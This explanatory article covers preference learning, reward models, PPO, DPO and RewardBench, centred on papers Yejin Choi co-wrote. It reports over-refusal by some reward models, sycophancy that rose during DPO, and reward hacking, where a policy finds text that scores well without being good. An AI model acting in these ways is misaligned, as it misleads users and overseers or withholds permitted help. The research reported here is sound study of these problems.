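# Yejin Choi's research on reward models and preference learning

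## How language models learn from preferences, and Choi's part in the research

Yejin Choi is a computer scientist who works on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. Much of her research concerns common sense in machines. She is a professor and senior fellow at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence, according to her Stanford profile. In 2024, when she worked at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, she co-wrote two papers on how language models learn from preferences between answers.

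Learning from preferences comes late in a chatbot's training. A language model first learns to predict the next word across a huge body of internet text. Developers then fine-tune it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning, which produces an "SFT model"), and after that they adjust it using judgments about which of several answers is better. In the classic version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict those judgments. It gives each answer a score, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring answers.

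In *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling*, Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024) introduced RewardBench, a test of whether reward models give the better of two answers the higher score. The final version, *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), appeared in the proceedings of a computational linguistics conference. Lambert and colleagues left open, as "a crucial next step", whether a reward model that scores well on a benchmark also trains a better language model. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this directly in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, where they changed the ingredients of preference training one at a time and measured how the resulting language models performed.

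RewardBench has twelve authors, including Choi, with Nathan Lambert listed first. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* has nine, also including Choi, with Hamish Ivison listed first. Lambert, Valentina Pyatkin, Noah Smith, Hannaneh Hajishirzi and Choi worked on both papers. Each paper's conclusions are its group's joint work and not necessarily Choi's personal opinions.

### Choi's earlier papers and public statements

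Choi was already working on training by reward in 2022, as the last-named author of two papers. *Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for making a language model unlearn habits such as toxic or repetitive writing. The model writes many continuations, an automatic scorer rates them, and the program sorts them by score into groups of equal size. The model then trains on all the groups, with a label in front of each text showing its group. To get good text after training, the user puts the top group's label in front of the prompt. On GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, this method reduced the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 attempts from 52% to 3.5%. PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm explained below, reduced it to 4.4%.

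In *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (2022), Rajkumar Ramamurthy and colleagues examined whether reinforcement learning, which had a reputation for instability, was practical for language models. They released a software library, a set of language tasks that use automatic measures of preference as rewards, and a variant of PPO that keeps the model from choosing unlikely words. Reinforcement learning generally matched preferences better than supervised training did. In one comparison, training with a learned reward outperformed supervised training that used five times as much data. Lambert and colleagues cite this paper for the claim that PPO works well on language models.

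Her link to the widely used Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) is less direct. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) proposed a measure of how hard a dataset is for a given type of model, based roughly on how much better the model predicts the labels when it can see the inputs than when it cannot. The paper appeared at a machine learning conference in 2022, and both of the 2024 papers cite it as the source of SHP. However, Stanford's page for the dataset lists its creators as Kawin Ethayarajh, Heidi Zhang, Yizhong Wang and Dan Jurafsky, not Choi. They used techniques from the earlier paper and ask users to cite it.

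Choi's public remarks on this stage of training have mostly been about openness. In her 2023 TED talk, *Why AI Is Incredibly Smart and Shockingly Stupid*, she compared collecting human judgments to "hiring human tutors to give constant feedback". She objected that companies keep most of this data private, and argued that it should be public so that others can inspect it and make sure it covers diverse norms and values. In a 2024 Quanta Magazine podcast interview, *Will AI Ever Have Common Sense?*, the host read out ChatGPT's statement that it lacks true comprehension. Choi replied that it sounded as if "someone coached ChatGPT to say the right thing". She said that without access to the data from this stage of training, outsiders cannot tell whether such an answer reflects coaching or some real capacity for introspection.

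A more recent Stanford profile by Morrison, in *Catalyzing Discovery*, also paraphrases Choi's criticism that standard training methods of this kind often smooth away the diversity of human views and narrow a model's responses. None of these remarks is about reward model benchmarks or the choice between PPO and DPO.

### Preference data

Training needs a quantity to increase or decrease, and nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* presents preference data as the substitute. Each item consists of a prompt and two answers, one "chosen" and one "rejected". In the interview with Quanta Magazine, Choi described evaluators giving a thumbs up or thumbs down. This simplifies the format in the 2024 papers, where the judgment is always a comparison.

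The comparisons may come from annotators who choose between two answers, sometimes with the option of a tie or a scale for how much better one is. Some projects have annotators rank four or more answers at once. Another language model can also do the judging, or researchers can infer preferences from votes on a website, as in SHP, a dataset of 385,000 pairs of Reddit comments. Early comments get more votes because more people see them, so a higher score alone is weak evidence that readers preferred a comment. But if a comment was posted later than its rival and still has a higher score, readers probably preferred it.

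"Preferred" is loosely defined, so what a reward model learns is loosely defined too. On the Stanford page, SHP's creators warn that the preferred comment is not necessarily the more factual one, and that visible scores influence later voters. RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture that accompanies Lambert's textbook, explains more generally that a reward model combines helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and many other factors into a single number, including the annotator's culture and the design of the interface.

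### The reward model and its loss

A reward model is usually a copy of a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs one number instead of a prediction of the next word. Write r(x, y) for the number it gives to answer y on prompt x. To learn from comparisons, it needs a rule that turns two such numbers into a probability. The standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general:

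P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂)))

Dividing through by the numerator shows that only the gap between the two rewards counts. The probability equals σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the recorded choice:

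loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

Suppose the model scores two answers 2.0 and 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the first answer has a probability of about 0.82 of being preferred. If the annotator chose it, the loss is −log 0.82, or about 0.20. If the annotator chose the other answer, the loss is about 1.70, and training changes the scores much more. If the two scores are equal, the probability is one half and the loss is about 0.69, whichever answer the annotator chose.

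Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same loss as 2.0 and 0.5. Training therefore does not set the absolute level of the scores, so a reward of 2.0 from one model cannot be compared with a reward of 2.0 from another. Ivison and colleagues note that reward models trained under different settings can have very different output ranges, although their PPO runs worked without any rescaling.

### PPO: generating answers and scoring them

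Proximal policy optimization (PPO) uses the finished reward model to train the language model, which in this setting has the name "policy". It needs a supply of prompts but no prepared answers to them. One round, as Ivison and colleagues ran it, goes like this:

1. The policy writes an answer to each prompt in a batch (64 prompts in their standard setup).
2. The reward model gives each complete answer a score.
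3. The program subtracts a penalty for drifting away from a frozen reference model, normally the SFT model from which training began.
4. An update makes the words that led to better results than expected more likely, and the words that led to worse results less likely.

The next round starts from the updated policy, so the answers keep changing as the model does. Over the whole run, training tries to maximize

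average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the policy and π_ref the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it is the average, over the policy's own answers, of log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). The weight β sets the price of drifting.

In practice, the program subtracts the penalty token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) and adds the reward model's score at the last token. Suppose an answer's log-probability is 20 nats higher under the policy than under the reference model. A nat is one unit of natural logarithm, so each nat makes the answer about 2.7 times as likely. With β = 0.05, the value Ivison and colleagues normally used, the penalty is 1.0, which reduces a reward model score of 2.0 to 1.0.

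The penalty is needed because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgment, and a policy optimized hard against it will find text that scores well without being good. Researchers call this reward hacking. Ramamurthy and colleagues showed it on a small task, in which GPT-2 continued film reviews in a positive tone and a sentiment classifier supplied the reward. Without the penalty, the policy easily reached high rewards, but its text became less natural, as measured by the probability another language model assigned to it. The right β also depends on the reward model. Ivison and colleagues lowered it to 0.0325 for their largest reward models, which tolerated more drift in the policy than the smaller ones did.

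In step 4, the score arrives only at the end of an answer, but the update has to change the probability of each token. PPO therefore trains another network, the value model, to estimate from an unfinished answer how much reward is still to come. The algorithm raises or lowers each token's probability based on the "advantage", the difference between the actual result and this estimate. PPO also limits how much a single update can gain by changing a token's probability, which is what "proximal" refers to. In Ivison and colleagues' runs, the limit was 20% in either direction.

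### DPO: preferences without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, aims at the same objective and skips most of this machinery. It rests on a piece of algebra. For any given reward, the policy that best balances reward against the KL penalty has a known form:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

This policy starts from the reference model's probabilities and raises those of high-reward answers. Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving the equation for the reward gives

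r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

So any policy can be treated as the best response to some reward, and this formula recovers that reward from the policy's own probabilities. It is the policy's implicit reward. Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, which is hopeless, but Z(x) depends only on the prompt. When one subtracts the rewards of two answers to the same prompt, it cancels. Since the Bradley-Terry model uses nothing but that difference, the implicit reward can go straight into the reward model's loss:

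loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen|x) / π_ref(chosen|x)) − β log(π(rejected|x) / π_ref(rejected|x)))

At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the predicted probability that the chosen answer wins is one half. If training then raises the chosen answer's log-probability by 4 nats and lowers the rejected answer's by 2, the gap in implicit reward with β = 0.1 is 0.1 × (4 + 2) = 0.6. The predicted probability rises to about 0.65, and the loss falls from 0.69 to about 0.44.

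The loss would be the same if the chosen answer had fallen by 2 nats and the rejected one by 8. DPO's loss falls as the gap between the two answers widens, even if the chosen answer doesn't become more likely. Ivison and colleagues set β to 0.01 for DPO, which gives the same 6-nat gap a probability of only about 0.515, so the policy has to move ten times as far from the reference model to reach 0.65.

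Researchers can also use the implicit reward to test a DPO-trained model as a reward model, by checking whether the chosen answer has a higher log-ratio than the rejected one. Lambert and colleagues did this in RewardBench for models whose reference model was available.

### What separates the two in practice

PPO learns from answers that the policy has just written, so it needs a reward model to score them. It can also use prompts for which nobody has compared answers. DPO learns from a fixed set of answers, often written by other models. Ivison and colleagues suggest that this may limit what a DPO model explores and so hurt its training. In their experiments, PPO scored a modest 0.7 points higher than DPO on average.

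DPO takes much less computation than PPO. It uses only the policy and the reference model, while PPO adds a value model and a reward model, and the reward model has to be trained separately. Ivison and colleagues found that generating answers took up more than 95% of PPO's training time, and one standard run of a 13-billion-parameter model lasted 60 hours. They did not directly compare the total computation each method uses, though they describe PPO's as significantly higher. By then, DPO was widely popular among developers of open models because it was easy to use.

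## How RewardBench tests reward models and what it found

Before RewardBench, developers usually tested reward models on comparisons from earlier RLHF projects, such as Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers or OpenAI's data on summaries. Lambert and colleagues point out that annotators disagreed about these comparisons so often that the highest achievable accuracy is about 60 to 70%. A score of 65% may therefore be close to the best possible result or well below it. Newer preference datasets, such as UltraFeedback and Nectar, came without test sets.

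Lambert and colleagues looked for pairs of answers in which one is better for a reason a person can check, such as a bug in a program or a wrong fact in the other. They argue that a good reward model should always pick the better answer in these pairs.

### The test and its score

The reward model scores the prompt with the chosen answer, then the same prompt with the rejected answer. If the chosen answer scores higher by any margin, the pair counts as a win, and accuracy is the percentage of wins. Random scoring would give 50% accuracy. For a DPO model, the score is the implicit reward. General chat models such as GPT-4 don't output a reward, so researchers prompt them to pick the better answer.

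RewardBench has four core sections and a fifth, Prior Sets, which reuses older test data. Each section draws on several sources, and the table gives one example from each.

| Section | Pairs | One way the researchers made pairs (chosen answer first) |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 358 | An answer from GPT-4 Turbo, and one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model |
| Chat Hard | 456 | A correct answer, and an answer to a similar but different instruction that GPT-4 wrote |
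| Safety | 740 | GPT-3.5's refusal of a dangerous request, and an uncensored model's harmful answer |
| Reasoning | 1,431 | Working code, and the same code with a bug |
| Prior Sets | 17,154 | Two Reddit comments from SHP, with a wide gap in votes |

The core sections add up to 2,985 pairs. An appendix to the paper gives 2,958, probably because someone swapped two digits.

The Safety category tests whether a reward model wrongly favors answering harmful requests or refusing harmless ones. In 250 of its pairs, the request is harmless but contains alarming words. For example, when a user asks how to describe an assassination in a book, the chosen answer gives writing advice and the rejected one refuses. In the Reasoning category, the code pairs cover six programming languages, and the two answers in a pair often differ by only one or two tokens.

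The final score is a weighted average of the sections. Lambert and colleagues give maths and code equal weight within Reasoning. Prior Sets gets half the weight of the other sections, because its data is noisy and its tasks are poorly defined. For ArmoRM-Llama3-8B, an open reward model based on Meta's Llama 3, the calculation (in the order of the table) is

(96.9 + 76.8 + 92.2 + 97.3 + 0.5 × 74.3) / 4.5 = 89.0

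Some models have no result for Prior Sets, so their score is the plain average of the other four sections. This helps them, since Prior Sets is usually among a model's weakest sections. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 88.1 this way and appears to be just behind ArmoRM, but ArmoRM would have scored 90.8 without Prior Sets.

### Results from 2024

All the scores here date from 2024, when the rankings changed quickly. Lambert and colleagues launched the leaderboard in March with Starling-RM-34B in first place among more than 30 models. They published fuller results later that year, covering more than 80 models, in which Starling-RM-34B scored 81.4, well behind ArmoRM. By October, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-27B was in first place, according to *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024).

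Most of the leading models scored above 95% on the ordinary Chat section, but Chat Hard was much harder. ArmoRM reached 76.8%, Starling-RM-34B reached only 57.2%, and several models did far worse than chance on the adversarial subsets. Most of Chat Hard comes from LLMBar. Starling-RM-7B picked the right answer in 80% of LLMBar's ordinary pairs, but in only 22 of the 92 pairs (23.9%) in its GPTInst subset. Guessing would almost never do that badly. In GPTInst, the rejected answer responds to a similar instruction written by GPT-4 instead of the original one. These answers look good but address the wrong request, so a reward model that mainly rewards polish will tend to score them higher.

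On Safety, the models fell into three patterns:

- **Balanced.** ArmoRM scored the refusal higher in 93% of the dangerous requests, and the helpful answer higher in 87% of the harmless requests with alarming words.
- **Refusing too much.** Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, from the Chinese company Alibaba, also got 93% of the dangerous requests right, but only 42% of the harmless ones.
- **Complying too much.** UltraRM-13b got 95% of the harmless requests right. It scored the refusal of a dangerous request higher in only 18% of pairs (a longer table in the same paper gives 30%).

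Training data can shift this balance considerably. Two versions of the chat model Zephyr differ only in how their developers filtered the preference data, including whether they removed refusals. One scored 74.3% on Safety and the other 61.0%. A system with a low score can still be safe, however. Lambert and colleagues note that some developers leave safety to a separate filter that blocks harmful outputs, and that the comparison may be unfair to those systems.

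Larger models did not always score higher. Scores for the Tülu 2 DPO models rose from 71.7 at 7 billion parameters to 76.1 at 70 billion, but Qwen1.5's largest model scored slightly below its smaller ones. ArmoRM, with 8 billion parameters, scored higher than all of these models.

### Classifiers and DPO models

When RewardBench launched in March, three of its top five models were DPO models. In the later results, the seven highest-scoring open models were all classifiers, meaning reward models with a dedicated output for the score.

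DPO models did reasonably well on the core sections and poorly on Prior Sets. The largest Tülu 2 model scored 97.5% on Chat and 83.9% on Safety, but 52.8% on Prior Sets, where the leading classifiers scored between 71% and 75%. Part of the gap may exist because some classifiers, such as UltraRM, were trained on the training portions of the same datasets. However, Starling-RM-34B scored 71.4% without that training. Lambert and colleagues do not identify the cause of the gap.

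Without a DPO model's reference model, researchers can only compare the probabilities the DPO model assigns to the two answers. Scored this way, Mistral's Mixtral model fell from 82.2 to 64.2. (These figures use a different average from the leaderboard, where Mixtral scored 74.7.) Raw probability is a poor guide partly because an answer's log-probability is a sum of negative numbers, one for each token, so longer answers tend to score lower. Substituting a similar but wrong reference model reduced accuracy to roughly chance. This matters in practice because some developers don't say which reference model they used.

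The leaderboard doesn't show which type is better in general, since its entries also differ in training data, base model and much else. Two later studies compared the types more directly. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024), which covers models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, the implicit reward consistently did worse than an explicitly trained reward model. For *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025), Razin, Lin and colleagues trained both types from the same six language models, with the same data and loss. The classifiers usually did better on answers like those in training, and on paraphrased or translated versions of them. The implicit rewards did as well or better on maths and code, which were new to both types.

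Razin and colleagues trace the difference to how each type computes its score. A classifier scores the network's internal representation of the whole answer, which can be similar for two answers that mean the same thing. The implicit reward depends more on the exact tokens, so training that raises it for one answer may leave it unchanged for a paraphrase, or even lower it.

They also tested a rival explanation, that a DPO model is at a disadvantage because it has to learn to write good answers as well as recognize them. They used the task of finding a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Such a route is hard to find but easy to check. The implicit reward picked out the correct route in 99.3% of test pairs, compared with 98.0% for the classifier, even though the DPO model could not write a single correct route itself.

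Their theorem shows why this is possible. A model can give every correct answer a reward at least δ higher than every incorrect one without multiplying the total probability of correct answers by more than exp(δ/β). With δ = 0.5 and β = 0.1, that factor is about 148. If the reference model produced a correct answer once in a billion attempts, the new model could rank answers perfectly while producing a correct one only about once in seven million.

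### Weak points in the design

For most of RewardBench, Lambert and colleagues paired answers semi-automatically, for example by matching a strong model's answer with a weak model's, and then checked the pairs by hand instead of collecting new human preferences. They discarded about 10% of the pairs from MT Bench, a set of chatbot answers that GPT-4 had rated from 1 to 10. In the 37 hardest MT Bench pairs, one answer was rated 7 or 8 and the other 5 or 6. Most of these pairs differ in style, such as length, and the team accepted GPT-4's ranking as long as there was some reason for it, which is a weaker standard than requiring the lower-ranked answer to contain a bug or a wrong fact.

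They took more care over length, because reward models tend to score longer answers higher. The chosen answers are generally about as long as the rejected ones, or shorter. One Chat subset pairs answers from two models that average 1,790 and 1,774 characters, and more than ten reward models still scored above 90% on it. Those reward models can evidently tell good answers from bad ones without relying on length, at least when the difference in quality is large.

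The paper also warns of contamination, in which a model's training data includes test material. Liu and colleagues found prompts in their training data that overlapped with RewardBench. Retraining on a cleaned version raised their models' scores, so the overlap does not explain their success. However, the leaderboard's entries are not independent of one another. ArmoRM's scores determined the labels for about 73% of the Skywork training pairs, so a bias towards some style of answer could pass from ArmoRM to the Skywork models.

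In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues found that minor changes to the input substantially reduced the accuracy of leading reward models, sometimes to well below chance. Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores roughly halved this drop on RewardBench's Chat Hard subset.

RewardBench's clearest flaw is in its maths pairs, where the chosen answer is a human-written solution and the rejected one is a model's faulty attempt. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* that the two differ in form as well as correctness. They explain on their project page that people often skip steps, while models write everything out. A reward model could therefore do well by favouring terse solutions without checking any mathematics.

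RewardBench's results fit this suspicion. An OpenAssistant reward model with only 1.4 billion parameters scored 95.1% on the maths pairs, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 67.3%. On the code pairs, where both answers have the same form, GPT-4 Turbo scored at least 96% in every language, while the OpenAssistant model scored between 49% and 68%.

Kim and colleagues built an alternative, RewardMATH, in which GPT-4 rewrites the correct solution to look more like the wrong ones. The reward model must then score it above nine wrong solutions from various models, so random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. ArmoRM scored 98.7% on RewardBench's maths pairs and 20.5% on RewardMATH, according to figures that *AceMath* (2024) reproduces. Another reward model, Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B, scored lower than ArmoRM on RewardBench (78.5%) but much higher on RewardMATH (51.3%).

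ArmoRM's fall is too large to be explained by the test having nine rival answers instead of one. If ArmoRM erred in only 1.3% of individual comparisons, it could fail on at most 9 × 1.3%, or about 12%, of the problems. Its accuracy on individual comparisons must therefore have been much lower with the new answers. Some of that drop may come from wrong solutions that are harder to spot, so it doesn't measure the effect of style alone.

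The maths pairs make up half of Reasoning and so a ninth of the final score. If ArmoRM had scored at chance on them, its total would have been about 83.6 instead of 89.0. This effect is limited, but it is larger than the gap between many adjacent models on the leaderboard. Lambert and colleagues had themselves warned that formats in the reasoning data might contain misleading cues of this kind.

### When annotators disagree

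RewardBench assumes that one answer in each pair is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which Choi and her RewardBench co-author Valentina Pyatkin co-wrote, later examined this assumption for preference data in general. The group obtained the individual judgments behind two datasets that had previously released only combined labels. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs with three to five each.

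Zhang and colleagues called a pair of answers "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which was better, leaving out cases where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference. By this definition, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. When the researchers read samples of these pairs, they found that the most common cause was length, a factor in 38% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. In one pair, the answers to whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift were 356 and 53 words long. Other frequent causes were formatting and prompts with more than one reasonable reading. Errors in the answers contributed to only 14% of the sampled disagreements in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Most of the disagreement therefore came from differences in taste or interpretation, although standard training treats it as random noise.

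Ideally, a reward model would give two answers similar scores when annotators disagree about which is better. Zhang and colleagues trained several standard reward models and found that they scored such answers about as far apart as they did when annotators agreed. Training on every annotator's judgment instead of the majority label did not fix this.

The group also measured how well the gap between the two scores identifies strongly contested pairs. They used AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly drawn contested pair has a smaller gap than a randomly drawn agreed one, so 0.5 is chance. The standard models scored between 0.40 and 0.49. These included a version of the Skywork model that led RewardBench in October 2024. That version matched only 65% of individual annotators' choices in MultiPref, which is within the range of the older test sets.

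Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model to predict a mean and a variance for each answer instead of a single number. A large variance indicates that people are likely to disagree about the answer. On MultiPref, this model detected contested pairs with an AUROC of 0.62, compared with 0.46 for a standard model trained on majority labels, and accuracy at picking the preferred answer stayed at 66%. The improvement is modest, and many contested pairs would still go undetected.

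Chat models acting as judges had the same weakness. On MultiPref, one such judge picked a winner in 74% of pairs on which annotators diverged and 73% of pairs with high agreement. Zhang and colleagues recommend that general benchmarks with such judges keep only examples on which annotators largely agree. If RewardBench applied the same filter, its code pairs would presumably remain, since whether code has a bug doesn't depend on the reader's taste. The hardest MT Bench pairs, which differ mostly in style, and some of the refusals in Safety would be less likely to remain.

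## Which data, algorithm and prompts improve preference tuning

Published models usually differ in several aspects of preference tuning at once, so comparing them doesn't show which difference helped. To separate the effects, Ivison and colleagues started every run in their main experiments from the same SFT model, Tülu 2 13B, which is based on Meta's Llama 2.

They tested the resulting models on 11 benchmarks in six categories:

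- factuality: exam questions from MMLU
- reasoning: GSM8k, a set of grade-school maths problems, and BIG-Bench Hard
- coding: two sets of programming tasks
- truthfulness: TruthfulQA
- safety: one test for toxic text, and one for refusing harmful requests but not harmless ones
- instruction following: three benchmarks, including two versions of AlpacaEval, in which GPT-4 judges the answers

The overall score is the plain average of the six categories. The SFT model scored 56.8.

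Ivison and colleagues rank preference data as most important, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. Average scores ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 depending on the dataset. Switching from DPO to PPO added 0.7 points on average, a larger reward model added at most another 0.6, and a broader set of prompts added nothing. The ranking depends partly on what they compared, since 14 datasets of very uneven quality leave more room for differences than two algorithms.

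### Preference data

To compare the 14 datasets (counting two versions of UltraFeedback separately), the team trained the SFT model on each one with DPO. The table shows seven of them.

| Dataset | Source of the preferences | Pairs | Truthfulness | Safety | Instruction following | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | – | – | 56.6 | 91.8 | 44.2 | 56.8 |
| UltraFeedback, fine-grained | AI model | 60,908 | 69.3 | 91.9 | 52.8 | 61.0 |
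| Nectar | AI model | 180,099 | 68.2 | 93.1 | 47.8 | 59.2 |
| HH-RLHF | People | 158,530 | 65.6 | 93.1 | 45.4 | 58.1 |
| HelpSteer | People | 9,270 | 60.3 | 92.5 | 45.2 | 58.0 |
| StackExchange | Website votes | 500,000 | 67.4 | 92.6 | 44.6 | 57.8 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | People | 20,465 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 50.8 | 54.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | People | 34,269 | 56.7 | 58.1 | 50.7 | 51.5 |

UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rated answers from 17 models, gave the best result. About half of its 4.2-point gain comes from TruthfulQA, which is the only benchmark in its category and so counts for a sixth of the average. Leaked test questions probably don't explain the TruthfulQA gain. The team used a version of UltraFeedback without TruthfulQA's prompts, and in a side experiment, training on 811 of those prompts alone left truthfulness slightly below the SFT model's score. The gain in instruction following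 is harder to interpret, because GPT-4 supplied the training labels and also judged two of the three benchmarks in that category.

Preference tuning left factuality within a point of the SFT model's 55.4, whichever dataset was used. Ivison and colleagues conclude that preference tuning on public data mostly improves chat abilities and style, and is much less useful for teaching a model new facts.

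The Chatbot Arena data, which comes from a website where volunteers compare chatbots, improved instruction following by more than six points but greatly reduced safety. The paper suggests that the volunteers generally preferred more toxic answers. But the safety score combines toxicity with refusals, so a model that learned to comply with harmful requests would also score lower.

Preference data can also have less visible side effects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate of sycophantic agreement with users in Olmo 3 7B, a later open model from the Allen Institute for AI, more than doubled during DPO and stayed high through the reinforcement learning that followed. None of the 11 benchmarks that Ivison and colleagues used measures sycophancy directly.

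UltraFeedback and HelpSteer both have per-aspect labels. Annotators score each answer separately for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and the average of these scores decides which answer is "chosen". HelpSteer nearly matched HH-RLHF with about a seventeenth as many pairs, which Ivison and colleagues take as evidence for per-aspect labels. The cleanest test compares the two versions of UltraFeedback, which have the same number of pairs. The version with averaged per-aspect scores reached 61.0, and the version with GPT-4's single overall score reached 60.3. This small difference means per-aspect labels can explain only a little of UltraFeedback's lead over the other datasets.

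The team also tested whether preference tuning needs high-quality answers. They sorted UltraFeedback's 17 models into strong, middling and weak groups, and built 10,000 pairs from each group's answers. In each pair, the chosen answer was the group's best for that prompt and the rejected one was a random lower-scoring answer. The resulting models averaged 57.3, 58.1 and 57.5, so answers from GPT-4 and other strong models were no more useful than answers from models such as Alpaca 7B. But all three averages are close to the SFT model's 56.8, so the test was poorly suited to detecting a difference.

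*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on that model family, provides stronger evidence. Further fine-tuning on answers from Qwen3 32B, a strong open model, made the developers' own model worse. But DPO improved the model when they used the same kind of answers as the chosen half of preference pairs and answers from the tiny Qwen3 0.6B as the rejected half. They argue that the gap in quality between the two answers matters more than how good either one is. This might also help explain why the three UltraFeedback groups gained so little, since each pair came from models of roughly similar strength.

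### PPO compared with DPO

To compare DPO and PPO, Ivison and colleagues used five datasets, cutting the larger ones to 60,908 pairs. They trained PPO's reward model on the same pairs they used for DPO and took PPO's prompts from the same dataset. The last four columns show how each category changed from DPO to PPO.

| Dataset | DPO average | PPO average | Coding | Safety | Reasoning | Truthfulness |
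|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | +4.0 | +0.6 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | +0.5 | +12.1 | −1.0 | −2.7 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 | +1.7 | −0.6 | +1.0 | −2.0 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | +6.6 | −0.7 | +5.4 | −8.0 |
| UltraFeedback, fine-grained | 61.0 | 62.2 | +1.8 | −0.1 | +1.1 | +2.2 |
| Mean change | | +0.7 | +2.9 | +2.3 | +1.3 | −2.5 |

PPO had a higher average score than DPO on all five datasets, and the difference is statistically significant (p below 0.05). Coding was better with PPO every time, but the gain in safety comes almost entirely from Chatbot Arena, where safety fell about half as much with PPO as with DPO. Truthfulness was lower with PPO on four datasets and higher on UltraFeedback, the best of the five. The PPO models were also far more likely to work through maths problems step by step without being shown how, which may account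 for some of the gain in reasoning.

The datasets rank in the same order under DPO and PPO, with UltraFeedback first and Chatbot Arena last. This supports the view that data matters more than the algorithm. With DPO, switching from Nectar to UltraFeedback added 2.6 points, more than twice the largest gain from switching to PPO.

PPO scores higher than DPO but takes much longer to train. On UltraFeedback, DPO took 9 hours, while PPO took about three days, plus about 10 hours to train the reward model. The team also tried a faster version of PPO that generates answers for 512 prompts at a time instead of 64. Training time fell from 60 hours to 12, but the average score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, about the same as DPO's 61.0. They attribute the drop to stale answers, since the model has already changed by the time it trains on the later ones in a batch. However, the same 64-prompt set-up scored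 62.2 in the main comparison, so a difference of half a point may be ordinary variation between runs.

The team repeated the comparison on Llama 3 8B, using the same settings. The SFT model scored 61.3 and DPO raised it to 64.1. PPO reached 64.9 with an 8-billion-parameter reward model and 65.8 with a 70-billion-parameter one. In one sentence of the paper, the team writes that DPO did better than PPO here, but this is evidently a slip, since their own results show the opposite.

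### Prompts for PPO

With PPO, developers can add prompts from an area they want to improve without collecting any new preferences. Ivison and colleagues tested this on maths by training with prompts from GSM8k's training set, maths prompts from other sources, or a random sample from UltraFeedback. With a 70-billion-parameter reward model and the GSM8k prompts, accuracy on GSM8k's test questions rose from the SFT model's 46% to 62%. This is a favourable case because the training prompts closely match the test questions.

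Weaker reward models produced the smallest gains. One 13-billion-parameter reward model, trained only on UltraFeedback, gave worse results with either set of maths prompts than with UltraFeedback's own prompts. The team suggests that the model could not reliably score answers to prompts unlike its training prompts.

They then mixed maths and coding prompts into UltraFeedback's, keeping the total at 60,908, to see whether this would make a better general model. The overall average fell slightly, by 0.3 to 0.7 points, with all four reward models they tried. UltraFeedback already covers many kinds of task, so the new mix may have taken prompts away from other areas. On Llama 3, the average fell much further, from 65.8 to 58.9, which is below the SFT model, and reasoning fell from 60.8 to 40.6. The paper doesn't explain this drop. The result comes from a single run with settings carried over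 from Llama 2, so the training itself may have gone wrong.

Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at Amazon ran into similar problems in *Rufus-Air*, when they tuned a 106-billion-parameter model against an open 8-billion-parameter reward model. With prompts from HelpSteer3, which cover a wider range of tasks than those in HH-RLHF, the reward rose slowly, while scientific reasoning and instruction following got worse. Prompts with complex instructions were also unsuitable, because the reward model could not reliably detect whether an answer met all the requirements. They settled on 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, after removing examples with empty or broken answers. Both groups' results suggest that developers should choose prompts whose answers their reward model can score reliably.

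### When PPO does better than DPO

Ivison and colleagues studied one family of fine-tuned models built on two base models, and tested only in English. Their 0.7-point difference is weak evidence about other settings, and it doesn't show what causes PPO's advantage. Later researchers have studied two possible causes, PPO's separate reward model and its use of newly generated answers.

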